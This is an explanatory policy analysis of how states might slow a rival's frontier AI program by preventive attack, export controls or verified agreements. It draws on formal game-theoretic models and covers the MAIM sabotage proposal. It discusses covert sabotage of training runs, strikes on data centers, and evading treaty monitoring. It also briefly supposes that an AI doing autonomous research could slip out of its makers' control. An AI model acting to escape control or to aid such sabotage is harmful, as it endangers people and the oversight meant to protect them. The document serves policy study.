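# Slowing a Rival's AI Program: Preventive Attack, Export Controls and Treaties Compared

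## What slowing a rival's AI program would involve

A government that fears a rival's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) can slow it in three broad ways, by attacking the rival's program, cutting the program off from goods it needs, or negotiating limits that bind both sides and that each side can check. The target in every case is a frontier AI program, meaning the people, chips, data centers, power supply and methods that a state or its firms use to build the most capable AI models. The United States and China are the main case, because their firms build nearly all of those models.

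Much of the fear concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, sorts the choices AGI would force on Washington and Beijing into four phases in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. In the first phase, both states are pursuing AGI. In the second, one is about to achieve it. In the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do.

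A government's realistic choices change from phase to phase. Export controls take years to weaken a program and treaties take a long time to negotiate, so they fit the period when both states are still pursuing AGI. If a government came to believe that its rival was months away from AGI, it could do little except act quickly, and probably violently, or accept the outcome. CNAS advises Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene. Once one state has AGI, it may be tempted to strike its rival to keep its monopoly. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival, and set out a framework of variables that shape the risk. When both states have AGI, the main reason to slow the other is that it might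 next develop artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

All of this assumes that a government can tell which phase it is in. CNAS concedes that the phases might blur if the arrival of AGI is neither discrete nor observable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a researcher at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, makes the same point against military action, arguing that there is no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack.

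It also assumes that the rival is trying to build AGI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a tool. CNAS is less categorical. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not as central there as in Silicon Valley. CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives. So a government could start a war over a breakthrough that its rival was not seeking, or one that would have changed less than it feared.

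### What a frontier program depends on

Most proposals for slowing a program focus on its chips, the specialized processors on which firms train and run large models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons for this focus. Chips are physical objects that an outsider can detect. Suppliers can deny them to a buyer. They can be counted, and their speeds and memory are known, so it is possible to estimate a program's total compute, or computing power. And their supply chain, which includes firms such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, has a few bottlenecks. Chips are also slow to replace. When the paper was published, companies with multibillion-dollar budgets were waiting months or years for large orders.

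A program's need for new chips matters as much as the chips it already has. From 2010 to March 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months, while the compute that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. At that rate, training compute grew sixteenfold in two years. Better chips account for about a factor of two, and developers had to get the remaining factor of eight or so by building ever larger clusters. A program that loses access to new chips therefore keeps what it has but falls further behind for as long as its competitors keep buying. The weak point in this reasoning is that compute is only a proxy for capability, and *Computing Power* itself acknowledges that some unforeseen improvement might let a developer do far more with far fewer chips.

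Data centers, the buildings that house the chips, are easy to find because of their size and power connections, and one missile can wreck one building. But *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* counts hundreds of AI-related targets in each country and concludes that neither could hit them all in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The number of targets is also growing quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) projects that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, roughly 2 percent of US output, and that worldwide spending on data centers will approach $1 trillion. A foreign government cannot withhold a building that its rival puts up at home, and can only stop the rival from renting computing power abroad.

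Power plants and transmission lines are as visible as data centers and harder to hide. They serve homes and hospitals, so attacking them would also harm civilians. An embargo on electricity would have little effect on a country that generates its own.

*Computing Power* identifies human capital as the hardest input to quantify, and an outside government can seldom tell which researchers a program could not do without. It can bar its own citizens from working for the rival, but it cannot do the same to people the rival trained. States have killed or threatened scientists in nuclear programs. A program needs years to recover if the victims were irreplaceable, which is difficult to know beforehand.

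A rival's AI program is hardest to slow through algorithms and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Both are information that can be copied at almost no cost, so destroying one copy achieves little if another exists. Once a developer publishes its weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Withholding algorithms or weights means keeping them secret, and a rival that steals weights skips much of the work. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. China may reason the same way about American models.

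### Attack, denial and agreement

Preventive attack is the use of force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, uses a looser definition in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. His definition includes cyberattacks, assassinations, coercive threats and psychological operations as well as missiles. This breadth is useful because the methods differ so much in how extreme they are and how easily the victim can identify the attacker. No state could bomb American data centers anonymously. Subtle sabotage might stay secret, but an operation small enough to hide or deny will often do less damage. Kinetic strikes, which destroy things physically, for example with missiles, bombs or drones, are at the violent end of the range.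 The sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes states should threaten, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is near the other end.

People often mistakenly call preventive attacks preemptive. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study Mueller led for the US Air Force, reserves "preemptive" for an attack on an enemy who seems about to attack. Its standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967. A preventive attack responds to a more distant threat. The attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later, usually because the balance of power is shifting against it. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor was preventive, and so was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defense, but usually not a preventive one.

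*Striking First* argues that the appeal of attacking first depends on two things: how certain it is that the enemy will otherwise attack, and how much the attacker gains by going first. The case for attacking an AI program looks weak on certainty, because several uncertain steps separate a training run from any harm: the model has to work, someone has to turn it into a military advantage, and leaders have to decide to use it. Political drawbacks also matter, and the study cites Israel's decision in October 1973 not to strike Egypt preemptively despite considerable military advantages.

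Leaders could persuade themselves that an attack was preemptive if they thought the rival was about to use AI to disarm their nuclear forces. James Fearon, another contributor to the 2025 collection, doubts that AGI could give anyone high confidence in such a disarming strike, since the defender can use decoys, move its launchers and cut its systems off from outside networks. Mueller replies that stability depends on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right.

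Export controls are legal limits on selling specified goods, software or services to specified countries or buyers. The American rules of October 7, 2022 prohibited selling Chinese organizations the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the equipment and software for making advanced chips. Washington updated them a year later. Sanctions are broader economic penalties meant to change a state's behavior or drain its resources, whatever it spends them on. Neither involves force, but China responded to the chip rules with its own controls on raw materials for chipmaking. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists a stronger incentive to build a domestic chip industry among the drawbacks of denying a country chips. The American rules also left a possible loophole, since a customer who cannot buy a chip may be able to rent time on one.

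Under negotiated limits, both states agree to stay below a set threshold. This could be an amount of training compute, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). President Biden's 2023 executive order used this measure when it required American developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations. The hard part is verifying that the other side complies. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the 2025 collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector would have to see economic and military secrets to tell them apart.

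One proposed remedy is to use a data center that both sides trust to re-run a sample of a developer's declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that such a facility might take years of joint effort, since each side would suspect hidden flaws planted in the chip supply chain. Diplomacy is at an early stage. In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In June the historian Niall Ferguson still saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026).

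A state can also choose not to slow its rivals. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that a state make its own AI industry resilient enough to deter attack. Leaving rivals alone is the baseline for judging each way of slowing them.

### Five questions

To compare an air strike with a license requirement or an inspection, one has to ask the same things of each.

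1. How much delay does it buy? The honest measure is time lost against what the rival would otherwise have achieved. Attacks and export controls aim to slow one side, while an agreement slows both and may leave the gap between them unchanged. This is a poor bargain for a government that fears coming second. It is a good one for a government that fears losing control of the technology itself.
2. What does it cost the state that uses it? Exporters lose sales and attackers lose allies and legal standing. A party to a treaty gives up some of its own progress and lets foreigners look closely at its industry.
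3. How likely is escalation, meaning a spiral into a larger war? Between nuclear powers Mueller is sure that some attacks are too limited or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response, and equally sure that nobody can know in advance exactly where that threshold lies.
4. How well can each side see what the other is doing? Inspectors need this to catch cheating, and so does a general choosing targets or an official judging whether chip controls work. A talk on Pentagon planning, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, draws the contrast with nuclear weapons, whose production requires enrichment plants and leaves radiological traces. AGI needs compute, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities around the world already have.
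5. How long does the effect last? A rival can rebuild what it lost, learn to make its own chips, or walk out of a treaty. Agreements may also weaken at the worst moment. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds that verification loses force as AGI seems to draw near, because little time remains in which to punish a cheater.

### Why the evidence is indirect

There appears to be no public case of a state striking a rival's AI program to slow it, though successful sabotage might never become public. Armed forces have hit AI facilities in wars fought for other reasons. Iranian missiles struck Amazon data centers and knocked American military systems offline, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Such attacks provide evidence about damage, outages and repair, but much less about how a great power would respond to a deliberate attempt to cripple its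 most advanced AI work.

Only export controls have a direct record. The United States has applied them to Chinese AI since 2022, and researchers can examine trade figures and model test scores. But any delay can only be estimated, because nobody can observe how Chinese firms would have done with all the chips they wanted. The longest record for force and treaties comes from nuclear and biological weapons. It is good evidence on how leaders behave after a strike or under inspection, but weaker evidence on timing, because rebuilding or concealing a data center is very different from rebuilding or concealing a centrifuge plant.

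The remaining evidence, from formal models and strategic argument, concerns events that have not happened. *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first choose how closely to oversee their own AI industries, then decide in each period until AGI arrives whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Such a model can show the conditions under which restraint would hold, but not how likely those conditions are. Strategic argument addresses a wider range of questions less precisely, and is most useful for finding undefended premises that a proposal depends on.

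*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises in which participants work with a simulated National Security Advisor through an acute national security crisis involving advanced AI. The exercises can show which options people choose and what they wish they knew, though participants' choices have no real consequences. Technical research on verification covers the narrower question of what an inspector could measure and with what equipment, not whether Beijing or Washington would let the inspector in.

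## What formal models say about attack, pressure and agreement

War wastes resources that the two sides could have divided between them, so for any war there is some settlement that both would have preferred. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why even careful leaders might fail to reach one. They may misjudge each other because they hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep it.

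The commitment problem fits AI closely. If a state expects its rival's frontier AI program to shift the balance of power in the rival's favor within a few years, it may prefer to fight while its odds are good. The rival can promise to make no new demands once it is stronger, but nobody can enforce that promise. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or misinformed. Fearon stresses that the declining state may attack without expecting an invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

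Fearon's main historical case is Germany in 1914. German leaders watched Russian power grow and expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, where it could destabilize Austria-Hungary. Even if Russia had wanted to promise restraint, Vienna could not have enforced the promise, so making it would have achieved little. In Fearon's view, this made Berlin more willing to risk war but did not cause the war on its own.

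In his model, a rising state makes a demand in each period, and the declining state accepts it or fights. The rising state's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and p₂ in every later period. The declining state values a payoff one period away at δ times the same payoff today (δ is between 0 and 1), and war costs it c. It attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². The left side is roughly the size of the power shift. The right side is the cost of war multiplied by a factor that shrinks quickly as the state becomes more patient, because the state bears the cost once but the new balance of power lasts indefinitely.

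Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, lies behind preventive war, preemptive attack and disputes over things that themselves confer power, such as strategic territory like the Golan Heights. Advanced chips plausibly confer power too, since a state that sells them may later face a stronger negotiator. Powell also described a separate motive for war, in which a state may fight because deterring a threat forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it once.

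### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A leading state and its rival dispute a prize, perhaps influence over a region, that is worth 100 now and 400 later. The leader would win a war now with probability 0.6. If the rival's AI program succeeds, the leader's probability of winning a later war falls to 0.2. War reduces the leader's payoff by C, and the winner takes the whole prize permanently.

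If the leader attacks now, it expects 0.6 × 500 − C, or 300 − C. If it waits, the rival will concede all of the 100 at stake now to avoid being attacked while it is weak. Later, the leader could fight for an expected 0.2 × 400 − C, or 80 − C. The rival will then offer just enough to match that, or nothing if C exceeds 80. Waiting is therefore worth 100 + max(0, 80 − C) to the leader.

| Cost of war to the leader (C) | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting |
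|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 130 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 250 | 50 | 100 |

The leader breaks even on attacking when war costs it 200, or 40 percent of the total at stake. When the cost is below 80, raising it does not discourage the attack, because a higher cost reduces what the leader can get from bargaining later by as much as it reduces what the leader gets from fighting now. The leader's advantage from attacking therefore stays at 120.

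Both sides would prefer a certain deal to war. Let C be 50 for each of them. War gives the leader 250 and the rival 0.4 × 500 − 50, or 150. If the rival instead conceded the 100 now and left the leader 160 of the later prize, the leader would get 260 and the rival 240. But once the rival's program has succeeded, the rival can offer 30 instead of 160, and the leader will accept. The leader attacks because it foresees this.

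The result depends on the size of the shift. If the leader's later chance of winning stays at 0.5 or more, attacking is never better than waiting, whatever the cost of war. At exactly 0.5, attacking and waiting are equally good if the cost of war is 200 or less, and waiting is better if it is higher.

Fearon notes that the rising state can escape this problem by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let others make compensating territorial gains. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the case where the United States is the rising state and wants to convince adversaries that it would not trample them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. If adversaries are sure that it would, a believable commitment looks hard to make and may need technical breakthroughs. If they are unsure, which the paper considers more realistic, partial reassurance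 might be enough to keep them from attacking. In the example, too, the leader would not go to war if it could count on a later share worth more than 150, even if it got less than its full 160.

### Strike, controls and agreement on one scale

Governments also have choices short of all-out war. In the same example, the leader's expected share of the later prize, before war costs, is 240 if its chance of winning stays at 0.6 and 80 if it falls to 0.2, a loss of 160. An option that prevents a fraction s of the shift at a cost of K is worth 160s − K. The values of s and K below are also invented.

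| Option | Share of the shift prevented (s) | Cost (K) | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on the rival's program | 0.8 | 200 | −72 |
| Export controls | 0.3 | 15 | 33 |
| Agreement that holds | 0.7 | 30 | 82 |
| Agreement with an even chance of holding | 0.7 | 30 | 26 |

The strike ranks last even though it stops the most. It would be worth doing only if its cost fell below 128, and it would be better than a reliable agreement only if its cost fell below 46. An agreement needs about a 27 percent chance of holding to be better than doing nothing, and about 56 percent to be better than the controls. If the chance is 50 percent, the controls are slightly better. So on these numbers, the choice between controls and an agreement depends almost entirely on how far the leader trusts the agreement to last.

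The strike's cost is the least reliable entry in the table because it depends on the probability of a nuclear exchange, which nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. If the leader values an exchange at −20,000, a 1 percent chance of one would account for the entire cost of 200. A 0.1 percent chance would add only 20, and the strike could come out ahead. The calculation also leaves out the chance that one option undermines another, for instance if controls push the rival to build its own chips or a strike ends any prospect of a treaty.

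### Acting on uncertain knowledge

In the example, both sides know exactly what the program will do to the balance of power. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro dropped that assumption in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They observed that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm, which the other side may not be able to see. If it can see the decision, the threat of a preventive attack deters arming and peace holds. If it cannot, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its adversary knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence. In their model, the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit a state that was not arming. They use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their case.

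This kind of error is easy to make with AI, because satellites can find a data center but cannot show what its chips are computing. American officials who believed that Beijing was secretly racing for AGI could mistake an ordinary commercial buildout for proof. If Chan is right that Beijing is not racing for AGI, the United States could end up in Debs and Monteiro's worst case.

Better knowledge does not always bring peace, however. Powell's example is Britain, which went to war in 1939 as it became more certain that no concession it could accept would satisfy Hitler. Both results can be true, because transparency helps when the power shift is a choice that a threat can deter, but helps much less when the shift will happen anyway. An AI industry that grows for commercial reasons looks more like the second case.

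In Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's 2016 model of how such a standoff unfolds over time, one state works toward a nuclear weapon while another gets only imperfect signals of its progress. The observer can tolerate a program that seems far from success but is tempted to attack when it estimates that the bomb is close. An attack therefore depends on an intelligence estimate, which may be wrong in either direction. Their 2018 paper covers nonproliferation deals, in which the threatened state offers concessions in return for an end to the program. Waiting should increase the concessions required, since a state on the verge of success gives up more by stopping. The waiting period may be very short for AI, whereas a nuclear program usually takes years to go from first signs to a weapon, which leaves time for sanctions, talks and reconsideration.

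Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals so much that it makes the inspected state easier to attack. They trace this trade-off through Iraq after the Gulf War, the Cold War and the arms competition between the world wars. AI makes the trade-off harsher if Vaynman and Volpe are right that its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. An inspector who sees enough of a data center to rule out a forbidden training run may also have seen what an enemy would need to sabotage it.

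### The race to AGI as a game

Two RAND reports apply game theory to the race between the United States and China. One of them, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that does less to reduce risk. Exactly one country builds AGI first and receives A. The other receives B, a smaller amount that reflects the benefits of using the technology once it exists. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from catastrophic accidents, misuse or war.

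The outcome depends on whether (0.5 − x)(A − B), a country's expected gain from accelerating while the other holds back, is larger than c. If A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, which are again invented figures, the gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 before subtracting the shared cost.

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 7 each | 7 each |
| One accelerates | 7.2 to the faster, 4.8 to the slower | 5.2 to the faster, 2.8 to the slower |
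| Both accelerate | 6 each | 4 each |

With a shared cost of 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 6, when mutual restraint would have given them 7. With a shared cost of 3, a country that breaks away from mutual restraint drops from 7 to 5.2. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, so the countries face a coordination problem. Each has to believe that the other will hold back.

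Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, where p is the probability that it does not arrive in a given round. Each round also brings returns from ordinary AI progress: C to each country if both hold back, and F to one that accelerates alone. Restraint lasts if ((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F. The multiplier (1 − p)/p is small when AGI is far away and p is close to 1. It is about 0.11 at p = 0.9 and 9 at p = 0.1. The prize for winning therefore has little effect on the decision when AGI is distant, but dominates it when AGI is near. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* came to a similar conclusion about verification.

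*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. The outlook improves only when he includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of dangerous capabilities. These shared risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

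Root's equilibrium resembles the standoff in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), except that both countries choose sabotage in the one-shot game, while MAIM's proponents hope the threat of sabotage will make it unnecessary.

Abraham and colleagues find that repeated play can support restraint, while Root finds that it makes matters worse. Fearon's 1995 paper offers one reason why repetition might fail. He describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game does not help them, because a player who is shot cannot retaliate in the next round. Repetition supports cooperation only if the victim of cheating can still punish it, which might not be possible if AGI gave the winner permanent dominance.

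### Does shared danger restrain anyone?

In both RAND reports, a large enough shared danger makes cooperation possible. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it has the opposite effect once a race has begun. A state that expects its rival to deploy AGI anyway expects to suffer the catastrophe whether or not it holds back. The catastrophe is therefore part of the payoff to both racing and waiting, and cancels out when the state compares them. Tan calls the result a "suicide region," in which rational players deploy even though the expected outcome is negative, and finds that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

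The same cancellation appears in the table above. A country whose rival has already accelerated gains 1.2 by accelerating too, whether the shared cost is 1 or 3, so mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in Abraham and colleagues' game however high the danger. Tan starts from a different point, taking the rival's acceleration as given, while Abraham and colleagues ask whether two countries that have not yet committed themselves could agree to hold back. A state's expectations about its rival therefore matter more than its estimate of the danger, and warnings about catastrophe may do little unless each government knows that the other has taken them seriously.

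Tan's result also depends on the extreme assumption that the country that comes second gets approximately nothing. His main remedies are to make whoever deploys unsafe AGI liable for the damage and to share the winner's gains. Liability is hard to imagine between nuclear powers, since no court could collect the damages. Sharing the gains is more promising because the country that comes second would no longer be left with nothing. Tan is less optimistic about verification alone, which slows the race during development but can lead to a sudden breakout near the end.

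*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that may be unequal in capability. Each either pauses work on superintelligence or races, which in the model carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Four things determine the outcome: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control relative to the value of winning, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. If the relative harm from losing control is high enough, both states pause. If it is low, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly equal in capability. In between, either both would pause if each trusted the other, or the leader pauses out of caution while the laggard races to overtake it.

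The last case complicates the argument for export controls. Keeping a rival well behind avoids the near-parity at which racing is most tempting, but it can also leave the rival seeing a cautious leader as its one chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues find that pausing is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller and when there is moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, while confidence that it is within reach makes both sides race. If so, impressive results from AI companies may make an agreement both more urgent and harder to reach. Roussel and colleagues also point out that perceptions of the danger are rising, which favors an agreement.

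### How long an agreement could hold

An agreement can be worth signing and still fail after a year or two. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind it. Each side's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A state that secretly advances without being caught receives 3.2, and the other receives 0.6. Both pay for monitoring. If it exposes the cheating in time, the other side restarts and both fall back to 1.0.

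In this game, inspectors need only about a 32 percent chance of detecting cheating to deter it. Undetected cheating yields 3.2, detected cheating 1.0 and compliance 2.5. A cheater therefore gains 0.7 over compliance if undetected but ends up 2.2 lower if caught than if undetected, and the threshold is 0.7 divided by 2.2. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that verification could be far from perfect and still support cooperation, because an uncontrolled race is so much worse than mutual restraint. But a state that cheated despite a 32 percent detection chance would succeed about two times in three, so a leader who believes that a single success would be fatal will want a much higher chance than deterrence requires.

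Gan's main finding is that the longer a pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to catch a cheater before it overtakes the side that is still complying. At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader. This is twice its six-month lag, because most of its early progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and it has fewer left to absorb as it catches up. But computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in Gan's baseline, so a secret program that starts later has more chips. It would need only 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two, even though the visible gap in capability would not have changed.

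As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster and monitoring costs more, until it costs more than either side gains by cooperating. In Gan's baseline that happens at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If restarting the leader's program takes two months longer, the agreement ends at month 10.9. If both sides also do the same amount of safety research under verification, it lasts until month 25.5, because cooperating becomes safer and cheating less attractive. All of these periods are shorter than the five-year pause between Washington and Beijing in a plan published by the AI Futures Project, a research group.

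The United States and China may be more evenly matched than the leader and follower in Gan's model. In the model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement at the baseline cost. Parity therefore makes an agreement harder to enforce in this model, although it is usually thought to help negotiation because neither side has to accept a lasting disadvantage.

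Pressure can therefore help an agreement as well as replace it. Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a stand-in for chip restrictions, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's ideas lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. This suggests that protecting algorithms and model weights might delay a rival longer than denying it chips, though Gan does not model the cost or feasibility of either.

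Controls built into chips might also reduce what a cheater gains. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the stability of an agreement depends on how much the first state to defect raises its chance of winning the race. It concludes that if verification addresses the dangers that led to the agreement, an agreement based on it would probably be more stable, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead.

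Gan's dates depend on payoffs that he chose, and they change a great deal when he alters them. In one test, he replaces the game's mild risks with those of the scenario behind the rest of his model, in which a full-speed race ends in catastrophe about 80 percent of the time. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than join such a race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Fear of catastrophe thus gives both sides a reason to sign but also weakens the punishment for cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement is unsustainable by month 10.4.

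Gan also treats being overtaken as losing, which may not be right. In his baseline, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause passes the leader's frozen models, but the leader restarts and is still first to reach AI better than any human expert. If only reaching that level first mattered, cheating would not benefit the follower. Gan's monitoring cost covers only money and effort, and his model leaves out Coe and Vaynman's concern that inspectors might learn how to hurt the country they inspect.

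### Inputs the models cannot supply

Almost every result above depends on how much AI would change the balance between the two states, which no model can establish. That change is the fall from 0.6 to 0.2 in the worked example, the gap between A and B in Abraham and colleagues' game, and the runner-up getting nothing in Tan's. Fearon thinks the military shift would be modest. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, he observes that North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, even though it has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, which the side willing to run the greater risk can win, and earlier wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side won. Being richer and better armed would therefore help a rival much less in a nuclear crisis than in those earlier wars.

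If Fearon is right, the leader's later chance of protecting what it values most stays high, and the case for a preventive attack fails. Nuclear weapons do less to protect export markets or influence over third countries, and he accepts that early users of AGI might gain on the battlefield over marginal territory. Anyone estimating how far the odds would shift therefore has to specify what is at stake, since "losing the AI race" could mean losing a war over Taiwan or losing customers.

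Formal models also can't predict how leaders will judge that shift. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. But the paper also suggests that they might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if they saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage. The danger would be greatest if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A government could go from ignoring the problem to considering war within months, with little time to work out what settlement it would accept.

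The models also simplify the players and the path to AGI. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct the pace of development, although private firms build nearly all frontier models and may resist both a pause and a wartime footing. Most of the models have two players, so they leave out Taiwan, which makes the chips, and any country that hosts American or Chinese data centers. They also tend to treat AGI as a single event with one winner. If capability instead arrives through a series of models that the other side matches within months, there may be no moment when the balance of power visibly shifts and no date by which a state must act.

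Most importantly, real governments combine the options that the worked example compares one at a time. The United States restricts chip sales to China and has also agreed to set up a channel for talks about AI. To assign a payoff to that combination, a modeler would need to know whether the controls make China more willing to bargain or more determined to do without American technology.

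## The argument for threatening sabotage, and its critics

Governments combine ways of slowing a rival, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known proposal for doing so deliberately. It was published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They want states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that amounts to a bid for AI dominance, keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small rogue states, and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

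The proposal combines a prediction that great powers will disable threatening AI projects, whether or not anyone writes a doctrine about it, with a recommendation that governments accept this and make the standoff as stable as they can. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether Hendrycks and his coauthors were making the prediction or the recommendation. The difference matters because sabotage could be likely and still be a bad thing to encourage.

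### The case for MAIM

The argument begins with what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which on paper is the labor of a million researchers. But even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, ten years of progress would take one year, and a lead of a few months could become a gap that no rival could close.

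If the state that ran the recursion kept control of the result, it might build weapons that undo nuclear deterrence, such as sensors that find every submarine or missile defenses that stop any retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues call this position a strategic monopoly. They distinguish it from a weaker "subnuclear" dominance, in which a state could cripple a rival's infrastructure but would still have to fear the rival's nuclear weapons. If the state lost control, which they think is the likely result of a full-speed recursion with existing safeguards, the AI would endanger everyone, including its makers. The rival's survival is at risk in both cases, and promises of good behavior help only a little because even a well-meaning government can lose control of what it builds.

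They also expect competition to make governments reckless. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of more than one in ten if the alternative were losing.

They infer from this that states will act before a rival finishes. They cite as precedents Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and the American government's deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack happened. The precedents show that serious people consider preventive attack when a rival is about to gain a terrible weapon, but in the Chinese case the American government held back.

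The next step in the argument is that sabotage is easy and defense is hard. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building a standard one and could push the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling and later expansion would be difficult, and the longer construction would give saboteurs more time. The project would also remain vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders.

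Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder that starts with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, meant to spoil a training run without an obvious culprit. They compare it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment program. Open cyberattacks follow, then missiles or bombs against data centers or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. They expect governments to have little need for physical strikes.

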